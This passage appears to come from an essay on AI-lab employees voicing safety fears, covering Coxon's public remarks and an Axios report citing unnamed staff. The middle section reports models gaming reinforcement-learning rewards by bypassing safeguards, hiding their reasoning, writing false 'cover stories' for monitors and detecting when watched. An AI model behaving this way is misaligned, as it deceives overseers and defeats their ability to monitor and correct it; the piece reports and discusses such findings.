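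This is partly unfair. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, which *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) also mentions. He had also asked lab researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". But he did not say who would impose a ban, how it would be enforced or what would end it, and Holden Karnofsky had explained in 2023 why a badly designed pause could do harm. Coxon also told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to compete, so he could not be expected to have screenshots of such wrongdoing.

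Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness. An employee who thinks she needs documents to speak out will usually stay silent, because taking them could break her contract or the law. Coxon showed that she can say what she believes without them.

### The unnamed sources of November

On 24 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's posts, Axios reported much more specific fears. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said researchers were finding the newest internal models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

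The sources described two technical problems. The first is that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models now show less of the reasoning they write out before acting, which researchers have long relied on reading, and some have written a false "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

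Several employees also thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared that they would choose profit over safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps Marks was referring to senior researchers, while the employees were talking about business leaders. Or perhaps executives who soften their language in public sound complacent to their own staff too, in which case reticence reduces trust in them inside the company as well as outside it.

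OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even when this cost it money. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that employees were afraid.

Like the anonymous signatories of the July letter, the sources withheld only their names, so they were not held back by a fear of intensifying the AI race. Some may have been protecting their influence with the executives they criticised. They also had ordinary reasons for caution, since details of unreleased models are confidential and Anthropic was by then a public company, whose staff have to be careful about revealing anything that could move its share price.

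Their anonymity therefore shows that some reticence remains, but not how common it is or how much of it is strategic. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees in July, by Andrew Trask's count. Some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere, but even if all of them had worked at those two companies, they would have made up well under 1% of the staff.

Employees are clearly willing to say more under their own names than they used to be. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% and kept his job. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said openly in September that models can detect when people are watching them, and Coxon called this "a daily fact" of working with them. Employees still mostly ask for anonymity when they say that a particular model is out of control or that their own executives can't be trusted with it. Those claims would be more useful to a regulator than another estimate of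 the chance of doom. They will also become harder for outsiders to check if the labs keep their most capable models inside the companies, a solution that some people described to Mills.
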